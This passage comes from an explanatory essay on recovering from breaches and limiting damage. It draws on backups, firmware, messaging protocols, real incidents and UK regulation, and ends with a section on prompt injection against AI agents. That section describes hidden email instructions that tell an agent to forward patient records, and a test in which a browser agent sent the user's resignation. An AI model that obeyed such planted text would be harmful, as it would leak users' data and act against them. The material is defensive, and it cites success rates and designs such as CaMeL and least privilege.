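Suppose the company keeps its last 30 nightly copies, and staff discover an intruder who has been in compartment 7 for 14 days, the median dwell time in Mandiant's cases. The 14 newest copies may contain the intruder's changes, and the 16 older ones are clean. But espionage groups stay for a median of 122 days. After that long, all 30 copies date from after the break-in, so the company has nothing safe to restore even though every backup ran without an error. If it also kept one copy a month for a year, its newest clean copy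 would be four or five months old.

Staff also have to work out when the intruder arrived. Attackers entered the systems of the British retailer Marks & Spencer (M&S) on 17 April 2025, according to the UK parliament's Business and Trade Sub-Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025), and the company noticed late in the afternoon of 19 April. A company with nightly backups would then have two suspect copies. If its staff assume the break-in happened the day they noticed it, they will restore the previous night's copy and bring back whatever the attackers had changed by then. M&S traced the attackers' path back to the point of entry, which is possible only if a company's logs go back far enough.

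A digital signature on a backup shows that nobody has altered it since the company made it, but the original data may already have been tainted. Scanning the backups for malware helps if the scanner can now detect malware that it couldn't at the time of the break-in. Otherwise, it will probably miss the same files again.

The company can avoid part of the problem by reinstalling its programs from the suppliers' originals and taking only the patient records from the backup. That removes malicious programs but not false data. Suppose clinics change 2,000 records a day in compartment 7, and the intruder alters five a day for 14 days. Staff who compare the latest copy with the last clean one will find about 28,000 changes, of which 70 are malicious. If the intruder used a clinic's account, the malicious changes will look like the legitimate ones.

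### Attacks on the backups themselves

Criminals who encrypt a company's data and demand a ransom have an obvious reason to destroy its backups first. Most of the figures on how often they try come from companies that sell protection. Elastio's *The 2026 DBIR Makes Recovery Your Ransomware Plan* (2026) cites research by the security company Sophos in which 94% of ransomware victims said attackers had tried to compromise their backups. The attackers succeeded in 57% of those attempts, so roughly 54% of victims had their backups compromised. Their median recovery cost was nearly $3 million, compared with about $375,000 for victims whose backups survived. The compromised backups may not explain the whole difference, since a company that protects its backups badly has probably neglected other things. Another vendor's article, Geetoo's *A ransomware attack doesn’t start with encryption. It starts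 with wiping backups*, reports that backups were a target in 89% of attacked organisations.

The newest survey, Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), covers 2,158 organisations that had suffered a ransomware attack in the previous year. Attackers encrypted data at 56% of them. Of these, 66% used backups to recover data (up from 54% a year earlier), 48% paid the ransom and recovered data, and only 2% recovered nothing. At least 16% must have both used backups and paid. Sophos did not ask them to prove that the restored data was clean, so the survey is much stronger evidence that copies usually exist than that companies end up in a sound state. A company might pay despite having backups because they cover only some of its data or would take too long to restore.

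Attackers can disable backups without deleting them. A consultant at the security company Check Point told ITWeb that some corrupt the backup catalogue, the index that the software needs to find anything in the copies. The usual remedy is *immutable* storage, which prevents anyone from changing or deleting a copy for a set period. According to SecurityBrief Asia, the research firm Omdia reserves the term "absolute immutability" for storage that even a highly privileged administrator cannot alter, and its survey found that many companies overrate the storage they have. If one administrator's account can shorten the retention period to zero, the backups are only as safe as that account. Immutable storage also preserves any copy that was already tainted when it was saved.

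### Code that the attacker could not rewrite

If an attacker could change everything in a computer, including the program that restores it, that program could reinstall the attacker's software and display "restore complete". No test that runs on the same computer would reveal this. Recovery therefore has to begin with something the attacker could not change.

The problem is worst for *firmware*, the software stored in a device's own chips. Because it isn't stored on the disk, malicious firmware survives when staff wipe the disk and reinstall everything, and it starts before the operating system does. *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (Regenscheid, 2018, NIST Special Publication 800-193) describes mechanisms to protect firmware from unauthorised changes, detect any that occur, and recover from them quickly and securely.

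A computer built along these lines might start like this:

1. A small program that the factory fixed in the chip runs first. It contains a key for checking the manufacturer's signatures.
2. It checks the signature on the main firmware and runs the firmware only if the signature is valid.
3. The firmware checks the program that loads the operating system in the same way.
4. If the firmware fails its check, the fixed program fetches a spare copy from memory that the running system cannot write to, checks that copy's signature too, and installs it.

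Each program verifies the next, forming what engineers call a *chain of trust*. Nothing verifies the first program, so it is the *root of trust*. Winbond's *NIST SP 800-193 Resiliency* (2025), a chip maker's white paper, therefore calls for a protection layer rooted in immutable code, which an attacker can't change. The manufacturer can't change it either, even to fix a flaw.

Real designs often have more to protect. *Signed Recovery* describes the approach of EDK II, a widely used code base for PC firmware, which installs a signed recovery copy when it detects corruption, so that an attacker cannot permanently disable the machine. The code that verifies the copy and the database of accepted signatures both start out in rewritable flash memory, so the design depends on other mechanisms to keep attackers from writing to those parts of the memory. One computer may also need several roots of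 trust. A hard disk can have its own processor and firmware, and may need its own chain of trust to recover, according to TechTarget's *How can platform firmware be protected from attacks*. If the records company replaced a server's firmware but not the disk's, malicious firmware on the disk could tamper with the newly installed system.

A valid signature shows only who issued the firmware. An old version with a known flaw still has a valid signature, so the fixed program must refuse any version numbered below a set minimum, and the attacker must not be able to lower that minimum.

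### How new keys lock out a thief

Encrypted messaging offers the clearest formal account of recovery, because cryptographers can state exactly what an attacker stole and what the users regain. *On post-compromise security* (Cohn-Gordon, Cremers and Garratt, 2016) showed that some protocols can protect communication with someone whose secrets an attacker already has, which researchers used to think was impossible. This property is called post-compromise security.

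Suppose Alice and Bob's phones share a secret *K*, and a thief copies everything on Alice's phone, including *K*, then loses access to the phone. To make the next key, Alice's phone picks a random number *x* and sends *g*ˣ, while Bob's picks *y* and sends *g*ʸ. Each phone raises the number it received to its own secret power, so both arrive at *g*ˣʸ. At each step, the phones keep only the remainder after dividing by a large prime number. For example, with *g* = 2 and the small prime 11, if Alice picks 3 and Bob picks 4, she sends 2³ = 8 and he sends 5, the remainder of 2⁴ = 16. She then calculates 5³ = 125 and he calculates 8⁴ = 4,096, which both leave a remainder of 4.

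The thief sees the 8 and the 5. With numbers this small, the thief could try every power and find the 4, but the proofs assume that nobody can do so with very large ones. The phones then mix the result with the old secret:

K′ = H(K, gˣʸ)

*H* is a function that scrambles its inputs into a new key. The thief knows *K* but not *g*ˣʸ, and so cannot calculate *K*′.

Including the old *K* also matters. *Realistic, Strong and Provable Key Exchange Security* (Garratt, 2018) shows that a protocol that carries nothing over from one session to the next cannot recover once a thief has Alice's long-term identity key, because the thief can do every calculation that Alice's phone can. If the next key also depends on *K*′, the identity key alone is not enough to compute it.

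The guarantee holds only under certain conditions:

- Alice and Bob complete at least one exchange after the theft without interference. A thief who is intercepting their messages at that moment can send Bob a different number in place of Alice's, and will then know the new key.
- The thief cannot see or predict *x* and *y*. Malware still on Alice's phone could simply read them.
- Both phones keep the new secret and require it next time.
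- Nobody steals either person's secrets again.

This kind of recovery needs no clean copy and happens in ordinary use, even if Alice never learns of the theft, much as scheduled renewal can remove an unnoticed intruder. But the proof assumes that the attacker is off the phone, which is often the hardest thing for a company to establish. The damage also continues until the exchange is complete. *How fast do you heal?*, by Blazy, Boureanu and colleagues, compares protocols by how many messages an attacker can compromise before the channel heals.

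Garratt also considers a thief who can use a key for a while but cannot copy it, because it is inside a *hardware security module*, a device that signs messages without releasing the key. In a simple protocol, Alice signs *g*ˣ and sends it to Bob. During an hour of access, the thief can have the module sign a number *g*ᶻ of the thief's choosing, store the signature, and use it to impersonate Alice months later. Bob can prevent this by sending a fresh random number that Alice's signature must include, which makes signatures prepared in advance useless. An attacker who controlled the records company's sign-in service for an hour could likewise issue login tokens valid for a year, so staff who regain control must also cancel every token issued during that hour.

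### Why messaging apps recover less well

The messaging apps Signal, WhatsApp and Google Messages use a method of this kind, called the Double Ratchet. Researchers have proved that a single Double Ratchet session heals. But in Signal, what the user sees as one conversation can draw on up to 40 sessions. *Formal Analysis of Session-Handling in Secure Messaging* (Cremers, Jacomme and Naska, 2023) examines the layer of the app that manages these sessions. An attacker who has Alice's identity key can open a new session with Bob after all the existing ones have healed, and the attacker's messages then appear in the same conversation as Alice's.

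Signal's designers allow new sessions on purpose. A memory error may corrupt Alice's current secrets, or she may overwrite them with outdated ones by restoring her phone from an old backup. Without a new session, she could never write to Bob in that conversation again. Cremers, Fairoze and colleagues (2020) showed that a protocol that tolerates phones losing synchronization cannot provide post-compromise security in the strict sense.

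*Impossibility Results for Post-Compromise Security in Real-World Communication Systems* (Cremers, Medinger and Naska, 2024) proves more generally that if an app lets users continue after losing their current secrets, it cannot lock out an attacker who has stolen both those secrets and the identity key. An honest user who has lost everything else can restart only with the identity key. The attacker has that key too, so a contact's phone can't distinguish between them.

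Phones could pass a secret token from each session to the next to keep out an attacker who has stolen the identity key, but a user who lost the token could never return. A trusted third party could keep the token, but would have to give it to anyone who presented the identity key, including the attacker. Replacing the identity key regularly leaves the same problem with whatever authorises the replacement. Detecting the attacker is no easier, because a user who restores an old backup behaves much like an attacker.

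Apps can still do better against an attacker who stole a session's secrets but not the identity key. Cremers and colleagues recommend keeping only the current session and its predecessor, and using the older one only to receive late messages. They proved that this design recovers from such a theft. Signal's limit of 40 sessions appears to be left over from when it restarted sessions every hour and so accepted messages up to 40 hours old.

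The result matters for any system that lets people replace lost credentials, because the replacement procedure is another part that recovery has to trust. If a technician at the records company can replace a lost phone by answering a few questions, a thief who knows the answers can undo every other step of the recovery.

### Maersk's surviving directory

On 27 June 2017 the destructive malware NotPetya reached the shipping company Maersk through the update system of M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian accounting program that attackers had taken over. Zeus News' *Serendipity intervened to rescue world’s largest shipping conglomerate in 2017* reports that it crippled Maersk's network within seven minutes and did most of the damage within an hour. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *#Infosec2025* (2025), Microsoft broke the encryption, but only one device at a time, too slowly to be useful.

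Domain controllers are the machines that run *Active Directory*, the service that records who may use what on a Windows network. According to the Business Knowledge newsletter *Maersk’s NotPetya Meltdown*, Maersk staff found one uninfected domain controller in Ghana, and it helped them rebuild the rest. The company had not planned for it to be the only one left. A Maersk speaker later told a security conference that offline backups are critical even in very large networks. The records company needs an offline backup of its sign-in service above all. If staff have to log in through that service to reach the backups, they can't start the recovery while it is down.

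The firm Deloitte, which worked on the recovery, also took the malware apart to learn how to stop it from reinfecting restored machines, and checked more than 1,200 new servers in ten days, according to its *UK Impact Report*.

How long Maersk took to recover from NotPetya depends on what counts as recovered. ITPro's *Maersk rebuilt hefty IT infrastructure a mere 10 days after NotPetya attack* reports the chairman's statement that staff installed 4,000 servers, 45,000 PCs and 2,500 applications in ten days. Deloitte's *Delivering sustainable transformation* gives five weeks for rebuilding all of the company's technology. According to CIO Dive, the chairman thought such a rebuild would normally take six months, and said that business volume fell by only 20% in the meantime. The attack still cost Maersk at least $250 million. A promise to recover "within ten days" would need to specify which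 services must be working by then.

### Marks & Spencer and Co-op

In April 2025, attackers broke into two British retailers within about a week. In July, executives from both companies described the attacks to the same parliamentary committee.

| | Marks & Spencer | Co-op |
|---|---|---|
| Way in | Impersonation, partly through a third party | Impersonation of an employee to get an account reset |
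| Time to notice | Two days | Minutes after the first malicious activity, about an hour after the reset |
| Disruption | Online clothing orders stopped for seven weeks | Service restored after about two weeks |

Co-op's attackers got in by answering security questions, the same kind of recovery route that weakens messaging apps. Its managers told the Business and Trade Sub-Committee that staff spent the next day locking accounts and then cut off remote access. Six days after the break-in, staff found software inside the network still trying to contact the attackers' website. They blocked all communication in that zone and found that the attackers had reached several of its main controllers. They kept the block in place while they rebuilt about 40 key systems. Co-op says it prevented the attackers from deploying ransomware, but they had already copied data on all 6.5 million members, according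 to City AM's *Co-op takes £126m knock from cyber attack as boss quits* (2026), and recovery could not reverse that.

M&S also shut down systems to protect them, and its executives said that more than half were unaffected even at the height of the attack. Its chairman, Archie Norman, told the committee that safely restoring the systems it had shut down was the slow part. At first, staff could work on them only inside a protected data centre, which made it harder for an attacker to return but lengthened the recovery. Retail Gazette's *Marks & Spencer expects return to profit growth after cyber attack* (2026) reports that collection of online orders from shops also stopped, for nearly four weeks. In July, Norman expected work on some background systems to continue into October or November.

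Co-op may have recovered faster because it noticed the attack sooner and shut down its systems more aggressively, but two cases aren't enough to establish that. Co-op kept its online shops and payment systems separate from the zone under attack, while Norman said that M&S's mixture of old and new systems was hard to divide. M&S sold a third of its clothing and home goods online, so the same technical damage would have hurt it more. The attackers may also have done different things in each network, and the seven weeks and the two weeks are for different services.

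The costs are no easier to compare. Co-op (2026) estimated that the attack reduced its revenue by £285 million and its profit by £107 million, and attributed this to its own decision to restrict systems. The quick shutdown was therefore expensive too, but nobody knows what the attackers would have done without it. M&S first estimated that it would lose £300 million in profit before insurance. Marks & Spencer's *Full Year Results for the 52 Weeks Ended 28 March 2026* (2026) lists £131.3 million in costs related to the incident and £100 million from insurers. The company's adjusted profit, which includes the insurance money but not those costs, fell by £210 million, partly for other reasons.

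### What recovery drills can show

Co-op's leaders had practised for this kind of attack and found the practice most useful for settling who would make which decisions, since nobody could know beforehand which systems would fail. M&S had also run simulations, but Norman said they "were as nothing" beside the real attack.

A drill is good evidence that staff can read the backups and have the passwords they need, and of how long a particular restoration takes. It can also expose a circular dependency, such as recovery instructions stored on a server that is down. However, a full recovery may take much longer than the drill. If the records company restores one compartment in five hours, restoring all 20 with the same team and equipment would take 100 hours, even if nothing went wrong.

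Few drills test whether staff can recognise a tainted backup, but the company could run one that does. An engineer would make a harmless false entry in a test compartment on a secret date, and some weeks later the recovery team would have to find the last backup without it. If the team restored a later backup, the company would have found a gap in its logs without harming a patient.

No drill can show that a real attacker has gone, because the organisers of a drill know everything they planted, whereas staff recovering from an attack know only what they have found. Monitoring after the restoration can provide some evidence. If a remaining intruder had a 20% chance of being detected each day, the chance of 14 days without a detection would be only about 4% (0.8^14). But this assumes the intruder is doing something that monitoring could detect, and one who plans to wait a month before doing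 anything would also go undetected for those 14 days.

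## Putting a limit on the damage

The last premise of the records company's argument is that the harm from a breach stays below a stated limit. The engineers could offer an *absolute ceiling*, which the harm never exceeds as long as certain conditions hold. For example, "A breach of one compartment exposes at most 50,000 records, provided the walls between compartments hold." They could instead offer a *probabilistic ceiling*, such as "at most 50,000 records in 98% of breaches", or an *expected loss*, which is the average harm over all possible outcomes, weighted by probability.

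An absolute ceiling gives patients no information about what happens if its conditions fail. A probabilistic ceiling includes the chance of that, but if 98% of breaches expose at most 50,000 records, the other 2% might expose 50,001 or 1,000,000. An expected loss takes the worst cases into account. It can't show how bad they are, but it does limit how likely they are. By Markov's inequality, if the average loss is *E*, the chance of losing *L* or more is at most *E*/*L*, because a higher chance would by itself push the average above *E*.

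### The expected loss from one breach

Suppose an intruder in compartment 7 copies 1,000 records a minute. In 90% of such breaches, staff stop the theft after 30 minutes, when 30,000 records have gone. In the other 10% they are too slow, and the intruder copies all 50,000. If the compartment's boundary holds, the average loss is

0.9 × 30,000 + 0.1 × 50,000 = 32,000 records

There is also a 2% chance that the boundary fails and the intruder takes all 1,000,000 records. The expected loss is then

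0.98 × 32,000 + 0.02 × 1,000,000 = 51,360 records

The 2% case contributes 20,000 of these, or 39%. It pushes the average above 50,000, even though 98% of breaches expose no more than that.

Now add a 5% chance that the intruder has breached the sign-in service, which opens every compartment. The expected loss rises to 0.05 × 1,000,000 + 0.95 × 51,360 = 98,792 records. The other measures change quite differently:

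| | Sign-in service assumed safe | 5% chance that it is breached |
|---|---|---|
| Median loss | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| Expected loss | 51,360 | 98,792 |
| Ceiling that holds in 95% of breaches | 50,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Chance of losing every record | 2% | 6.9% |

An engineer who reported only the median would see no difference between the columns, while the 95% ceiling becomes 20 times higher.

The company can also use the calculation to decide what to improve. With the sign-in service assumed safe, the expected loss would fall by less than 4%, to 49,400 records, if staff stopped every theft within 30 minutes whenever the boundary held. Halving the chance of a boundary failure would reduce the expected loss by about 19%.

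The 2% case implicitly assumes that nobody stops the intruder during the almost 17 hours it takes to copy 1,000,000 records at 1,000 a minute. If staff still had a 90% chance of stopping the theft after 30 minutes, the expected loss would be 33,900 records instead of 51,360. To use the lower figure, the engineers would have to show that whatever breaks the boundary leaves the monitoring intact, because an attacker with an administrator's account might be able to disable both.

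All the inputs to this example are invented. A real company would need evidence for each one:

| Number | Evidence it would need | Why it might still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 records a minute | A measurement of how fast the database can answer, or tests of a cap on requests | The attacker uses many accounts at once |
| 90% of thefts stopped within 30 minutes | 29 surprise drills in a row without a failure, for 95% confidence | The attacker uses a method that no drill covered |
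| 50,000 records in a compartment | An inventory of every database and copy | Nobody remembered the reporting database |
| 2% chance of boundary failure | 149 independent attack tests without a failure, for 95% confidence, or a proof and an estimate of the doubt about its assumptions | Tests by one team tend to miss the same flaws |
| 5% chance of a sign-in breach | The supplier's full incident history and outside tests of its service | Breaches are rare, and the supplier may not know about all of them |

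The last two numbers affect the result most and are the least likely to have good evidence behind them. The engineers would do better to publish a range of expected losses, using, say, 1%, 5% and 10% for the sign-in service, than to defend the single figure of 98,792.

Estimates for real firms are just as lopsided. The UK government's *The Value of Resilience* (2026) includes KPMG's modelling of annual ransomware costs for financial firms, based on incidents around the world. For a firm with revenue between £1 billion and £10 billion, the average is £9.8 million and the median is zero, but one year in a hundred costs more than £232 million. A manager who set aside the average each year would have too much in most years and far too little in a bad one. The £232 million is a probabilistic ceiling for a single year, and the chance of exceeding it at least once in ten years is about 10% if the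 years are independent.

Past incidents may also be a poor guide to future ones. According to UK Finance (2026), the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole financial system, found that advances in frontier AI since December 2025 had increased the risk from cyber weaknesses.

### Harm that nobody can reverse

Staff can restore deleted or altered records from a sound backup. But if someone has already acted on a false record, restoring the correct one doesn't undo the resulting harm, such as an injury to a patient whose nurse gave the wrong dose.

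Staff can replace some leaked secrets, such as passwords, but not others, such as a patient's diagnosis. If they replace a stolen password before anyone uses it, little harm follows.

Thieves can also steal the *weights* of an AI model, the numbers set during training. Anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. The developer can't switch off the thief's copy or stop the thief from retraining it to remove its safeguards against misuse. However, while stealing 3% of patient records exposes 3% of the patients, 3% of a model's weights probably wouldn't give the thief a working model. Stopping the copying halfway could therefore prevent nearly all the harm.

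Unlike recovery, storing less data can lower the limit on irreversible harm. Suppose 20,000 of the 50,000 records in each compartment belong to people who left their clinics years ago, and the law allows the company to delete those records. Deleting them cuts the limit for one compartment to 30,000. It also cuts the loss from a breach of the sign-in service from 1,000,000 records to 600,000. None of the company's walls could reduce that loss. This limit doesn't depend on any trusted part working during an attack, but staff must also have erased the old records from the backups.

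An expected loss in pounds can hide the difference between a week's lost revenue and a permanent injury, because it combines them in a single sum. The company should therefore state separate limits for outages, leaks and injuries.

### How UK financial firms set their limits

The Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) requires the UK banks and insurers it supervises to set limits on disruption before it happens. The PRA's *Operational resilience*, which explains the rules, defines an *impact tolerance* as the maximum tolerable level of disruption to an important business service. The tolerance must include a length of time, and a firm can add other measures, such as the number of payments interrupted.

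To find the tolerance, a bank might assume that its payments have stopped and ask whether a one-day stoppage would endanger the bank or, if it is large enough, the country's financial stability. If not, it considers longer stoppages until it finds the point where the danger begins. The PRA tells firms to ignore the disruption's cause and probability when they do this.

A tolerance is a decision about how much disruption would be too much, rather than a forecast, so setting one doesn't require figures like the 2% and 5% in the records calculation. The firm still has to show that it can stay within the tolerance.

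Another regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), has similar rules to protect customers and markets, so one service can have two tolerances. In the PRA's example, a firm that looks after securities for investment managers judges that an outage starts to harm customers after six hours and threatens the firm after eight. The firm can concentrate on meeting the six-hour limit.

Covington's *UK Operational Resilience Rules* (2026) reports that the FCA saw stronger firms use scenario test results when setting tolerances. This makes sense if a test reveals unexpected harm. But a firm may also be tempted to set its tolerance at the recovery time it has already achieved, in which case the tolerance no longer marks the point where serious harm begins.

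Firms test themselves against "severe but plausible" scenarios, using paper exercises, simulations or live systems. They can make a scenario harder by removing more staff, suppliers or machines, or by extending the outage. They have to test for corrupted data as well as lost service, because the PRA doesn't count a service as within tolerance if its data is unreliable. The PRA also wants firms to test scenarios in which they expect to exceed the tolerance. The board then has to decide whether such a failure is acceptable and explain why to the supervisors.

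These tests focus on response and recovery, so they give little evidence about keeping attackers out. The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST thematic* covers a separate programme in which testers imitate real attacks on important financial firms.

In 2022 the Bank ran a voluntary exercise based on corrupted data, described in *Thematic findings from the 2022 cyber stress test* (Breeden and Mackinnon, 2023). In the scenario, an attacker helped by a malicious insider changes payee details at two firms at once, and staff discover it outside business hours. The Financial Policy Committee's tolerance for the whole system was that payments should go through by the end of the day they are due. The exercise supported the view that meeting this deadline could sometimes do more harm than missing it, since a bank that hurried to finish the day's payments from a corrupted list would be sending money to the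 attacker. The committee revised the tolerance to allow for such cases.

The participants also looked at ways to reduce the harm from a missed deadline, such as emergency cash and larger overdrafts. Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE, FCA and PRA joint publication* (2025) reports that many firms are testing whether they can switch to a third site or a stand-in service.

Firms had until 31 March 2025 to show that they could stay within their tolerances. A year later, the FCA's *Operational resilience* (2026) reported good progress. It also recognised that many firms would find this difficult in some scenarios, particularly a severe cyberattack or a major outage at a supplier, the scenarios that matter most to an argument that assumes a compromise.

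A tolerance also leaves out some harm. It applies to each disruption separately, so a firm with a 24-hour limit could be down for 23 hours every week, or about 50 days a year, without exceeding it. And it doesn't cover a theft of customers' files that causes no disruption.

### Physical limits

In 2007 researchers at the US government's Idaho National Laboratory wrecked a large diesel generator by remote command. They used a digital relay, a device meant to protect the generator, to repeatedly disconnect it from the grid and reconnect it out of step. Each reconnection wrenched the machine.

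The laboratory went on to develop *consequence-driven, cyber-informed engineering*, which Andrew Bochman and Sarah Freeman describe in their book *Countering Cyber Sabotage* (2021). Its starting assumption is that a skilled attacker who targets an organisation will get in. The method has four steps:

1. Managers and engineers choose the few events that the organisation could not bear, such as the destruction of a generator that takes a year to replace.
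2. They trace all the equipment, software, people and suppliers that could play a part in each event.
3. They plan the attack as an attacker would, including what the attacker would need to know.
4. They change the design so that the attack can't cause the event, or so that they can interrupt it in time.

As a last safeguard, engineers look for protection that doesn't depend on software. For example, a spring holds a boiler's relief valve shut. When the steam pushes harder than the spring, the valve opens, whatever command the control computer sends. Suppose the valve opens at 10 bar and the boiler can withstand 20. An attacker who controls every computer in the plant can turn the burner up fully and still not burst the boiler.

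The valve sets an absolute ceiling on the pressure only if it can release steam at least as fast as the burner can produce it. A valve that can release six tonnes an hour is enough for a burner that makes at most five, but if somebody later installs a burner that makes seven, the ceiling fails even though the valve hasn't changed. The valve can also rust shut, or an insider can clamp it, so it is still a trusted part. But a remote attacker can't reach it, and a mechanic can test it.

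Safety devices that run software don't offer the same protection. In 2017 attackers used malware called Triton to reach the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia, which were supposed to shut the plant down in dangerous conditions. The controllers had a physical key switch that could block reprogramming, but the switch had been left in the position that allowed reprogramming.

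A physical device limits only the harm it was built for. An attacker who can't burst a boiler can keep forcing it to shut down, so the plant still loses production. Some machines also can't be stopped safely. Cutting the power protects a turbine but endangers a patient on a ventilator. With a drug pump, a clinic could instead limit the harm by never loading more of a drug than the patient could survive receiving all at once.

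Physical limits are harder to apply to information. The records company could connect compartment 7 to the outside through a line that carries only 1,200 bytes a second. At 5,000 bytes a record, an intruder would need about 58 hours to copy all 50,000 records, even with a stolen password. But an intruder who wanted only names and diagnoses might need just 100 bytes per patient, and could copy those for every patient in about 70 minutes. The line would also be too slow for clinics to send X-rays.

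The idea suits model weights better, because the file is very large and the thief needs most of it. In a 2024 essay, *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research proposed limiting how much data can leave the computers that hold a model. At one million bytes a second, a file of a trillion bytes takes more than 11 days to copy. A thief who compressed it to a quarter of its size would still need almost three days. Staff would have that long to notice the theft, provided the thief couldn't get the data out another way, such as through a second cable or on a disk.

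### Losses that spread beyond one organisation

A company's limit on damage usually covers only its own losses, but many of the costs may fall on others. In late August 2025 attackers broke into the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover, which then halted production at its main UK plants for about five weeks. The Cyber Monitoring Centre (2025), a non-profit body that DW describes as funded by the insurance industry, estimated that the attack cost the UK £1.9 billion and affected more than 5,000 organisations.

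JLR normally built close to 5,000 vehicles a week in the UK, and the Centre put the loss to its UK manufacturing at £108 million for each week of the stoppage. JLR had nearly 1,000 direct suppliers and thousands more further down the chain, and some cut pay or laid off staff. According to The Independent's *Cost of Jaguar Land Rover cyber attack revealed*, JLR bears more than half of the £1.9 billion, so as much as £900 million may have fallen on others. Even if JLR had set a limit on its own losses and kept to it, that would not have protected its suppliers.

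The Centre's estimate is uncertain, with a range of £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion. The Centre made it in October 2025, before JLR had recovered, and assumed a steady return to full production by early January. Some of its information was anecdotal, and the estimate left out losses abroad.

Only one company's systems were breached in this case, and the losses spread because other businesses depended on it. The faulty CrowdStrike update of 2024, by contrast, stopped thousands of organisations at once. A failure at a large cloud provider could do the same. Computer Weekly reports a later estimate by the Centre and the insurance firm Parametrix that a 24-hour outage of a major Amazon or Microsoft cloud region would cost UK businesses between £650 million and £1 billion in direct revenue. The total could be that large even if each business had decided that it could tolerate a day without service.

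Expected losses don't show how likely breaches are to happen together. Suppose ten companies each have a 1% chance a year of losing 50,000 records. Their combined expected loss is 5,000 records a year, whether or not the breaches are connected. But if the breaches all come from one flaw in a shared supplier's software, there is a 1% chance each year of losing 500,000 records at once. Each company would still be within its limit of 50,000, but a regulator, an insurer or a team of investigators would have to deal with all ten breaches together.

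Adeney, Hitchins and colleagues (2024) argue in *Operational resilience in a macroprudential framework* that the banking system may not be resilient even if each firm is, because firms depend on each other and on the same technology. This is why the Financial Policy Committee sets its own tolerance for disruption to payments across the whole system. When the Bank of England ran a stress test in 2024, however, most participants did not have a mature understanding of that tolerance. The next test began in April 2026 and examines a disruption at a cloud provider, according to the Bank's *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)*. The Bank plans to publish its findings in summer 2027.

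## AI agents treated as already hijacked

The records company might also install an AI agent that reads clinics' emails, looks up records and writes replies. An attacker could try to take control of it by sending an email with hidden instructions, such as white text on a white background, to forward 500 patient records to an outside address. This requires no stolen password or software flaw. If the agent complies, the attacker has used the agent's credentials without obtaining them.

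In a *prompt injection* attack, an attacker puts instructions in text that a language model will read, and the model follows them as if they were legitimate. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a case from the company's tests of an agent that operates a web browser. The user asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply. While doing so, the agent opened an email that OpenAI's automated attacker had planted, and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead.

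### Why prevention may never be complete

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the NCSC published on 8 December 2025, David C argued that developers may never fully prevent prompt injection. The name suggests a likeness to SQL injection, the old flaw that let an AI agent into an Argentine healthcare organisation. Programmers prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command.

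A language model has no built-in separation between the developer's instructions and an outsider's text. It receives both as one sequence and predicts what comes next. Suppose a recruiter uses a model to score CVs, and one CV contains a hidden instruction to approve the candidate. Nothing in the model's design ensures that it will score that text as part of the CV instead of obeying it.

Developers can train models to ignore instructions in documents, or they can mark text from outside or scan it for attacks. David C expects such measures to make attacks less likely without ending them, and is wary of filters for known phrases because attackers can endlessly reword an instruction. A *confused deputy* is a program with special privileges that is tricked into acting for someone who lacks them. Programmers can usually fix this flaw, but David C calls a language model "inherently confusable".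 A language model may be unsuitable for a task if the organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk.

AI developers have said much the same. Two weeks later OpenAI wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and Anthropic called it "far from a solved problem" when it released Claude Opus 4.5.

Models have since become much harder to hijack. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model that the company trained to attack other models. It found a working attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of test scenarios, while human testers had managed 13%. OpenAI then used its attacks to train GPT-5.6. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives the results for *direct* attacks, which the user types, and *indirect* ones, which arrive in an email, web page or file. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports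 OpenAI's October figures for a newer model, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports Anthropic's for Claude Opus 5:

| Model | Test | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Direct | 0.05% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Indirect | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Sol | Direct | 0.01% |
| GPT-6 Sol | Indirect | 2.87% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser, model alone | 3.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser, with two added safeguards | 0% |

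The added safeguards scan incoming text and block dangerous actions. The zero successes came from 129 scenarios. If these were independent trials, a true rate of 2.3% would still produce no successes about 5% of the time. In a separate test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded against Opus 5 in 2% of cases. These rates are low for a single email, but anyone can email the records company's agent as often as they like.

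### Limiting what a hijacked agent can reach

The company's engineers can instead assume that once the agent has read an outsider's text, the attacker chooses everything it does next. They then use ordinary software to limit which tools the agent can use and where it can send data. David C recommends safeguards of this kind, which don't rely on a language model's judgement. OpenAI similarly wrote in March 2026 that designers should constrain the impact of manipulation even when it succeeds.

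Least privilege sets a first limit. An agent with a login for compartment 7 alone can reach only the records there. David C relays a stricter rule from an online discussion between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. The agent could then open no records while reading a stranger's email, and only a clinic's own records while answering that clinic's email. A hidden instruction in the clinic's email would therefore gain the clinic nothing it couldn't get by logging in.

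An attacker can steal data through an agent only if the agent can access private data, read text from outsiders, and send information out. Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". Removing any one of these abilities would stop the theft, but an agent that answers clinics' emails needs all three.

Engineers can test the limits on an agent by treating it as already compromised and sending harmful requests directly to the software that enforces those limits, so they don't need to trick a model. Fokou (2026) calls this method "Assume-Compromise Evaluation" in *PARALLAX*.

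### How CaMeL handles an email

In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich describe CaMeL, a system they designed to let an agent keep all three abilities while software controls how they combine. CaMeL builds on Willison's earlier proposal to use two language models, a *privileged* model that plans the work and never receives text from outsiders, and a *quarantined* model that reads that text but can't use any tools.

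Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains the design with an example in which a user asks the agent to find Bob's address in their latest email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting.

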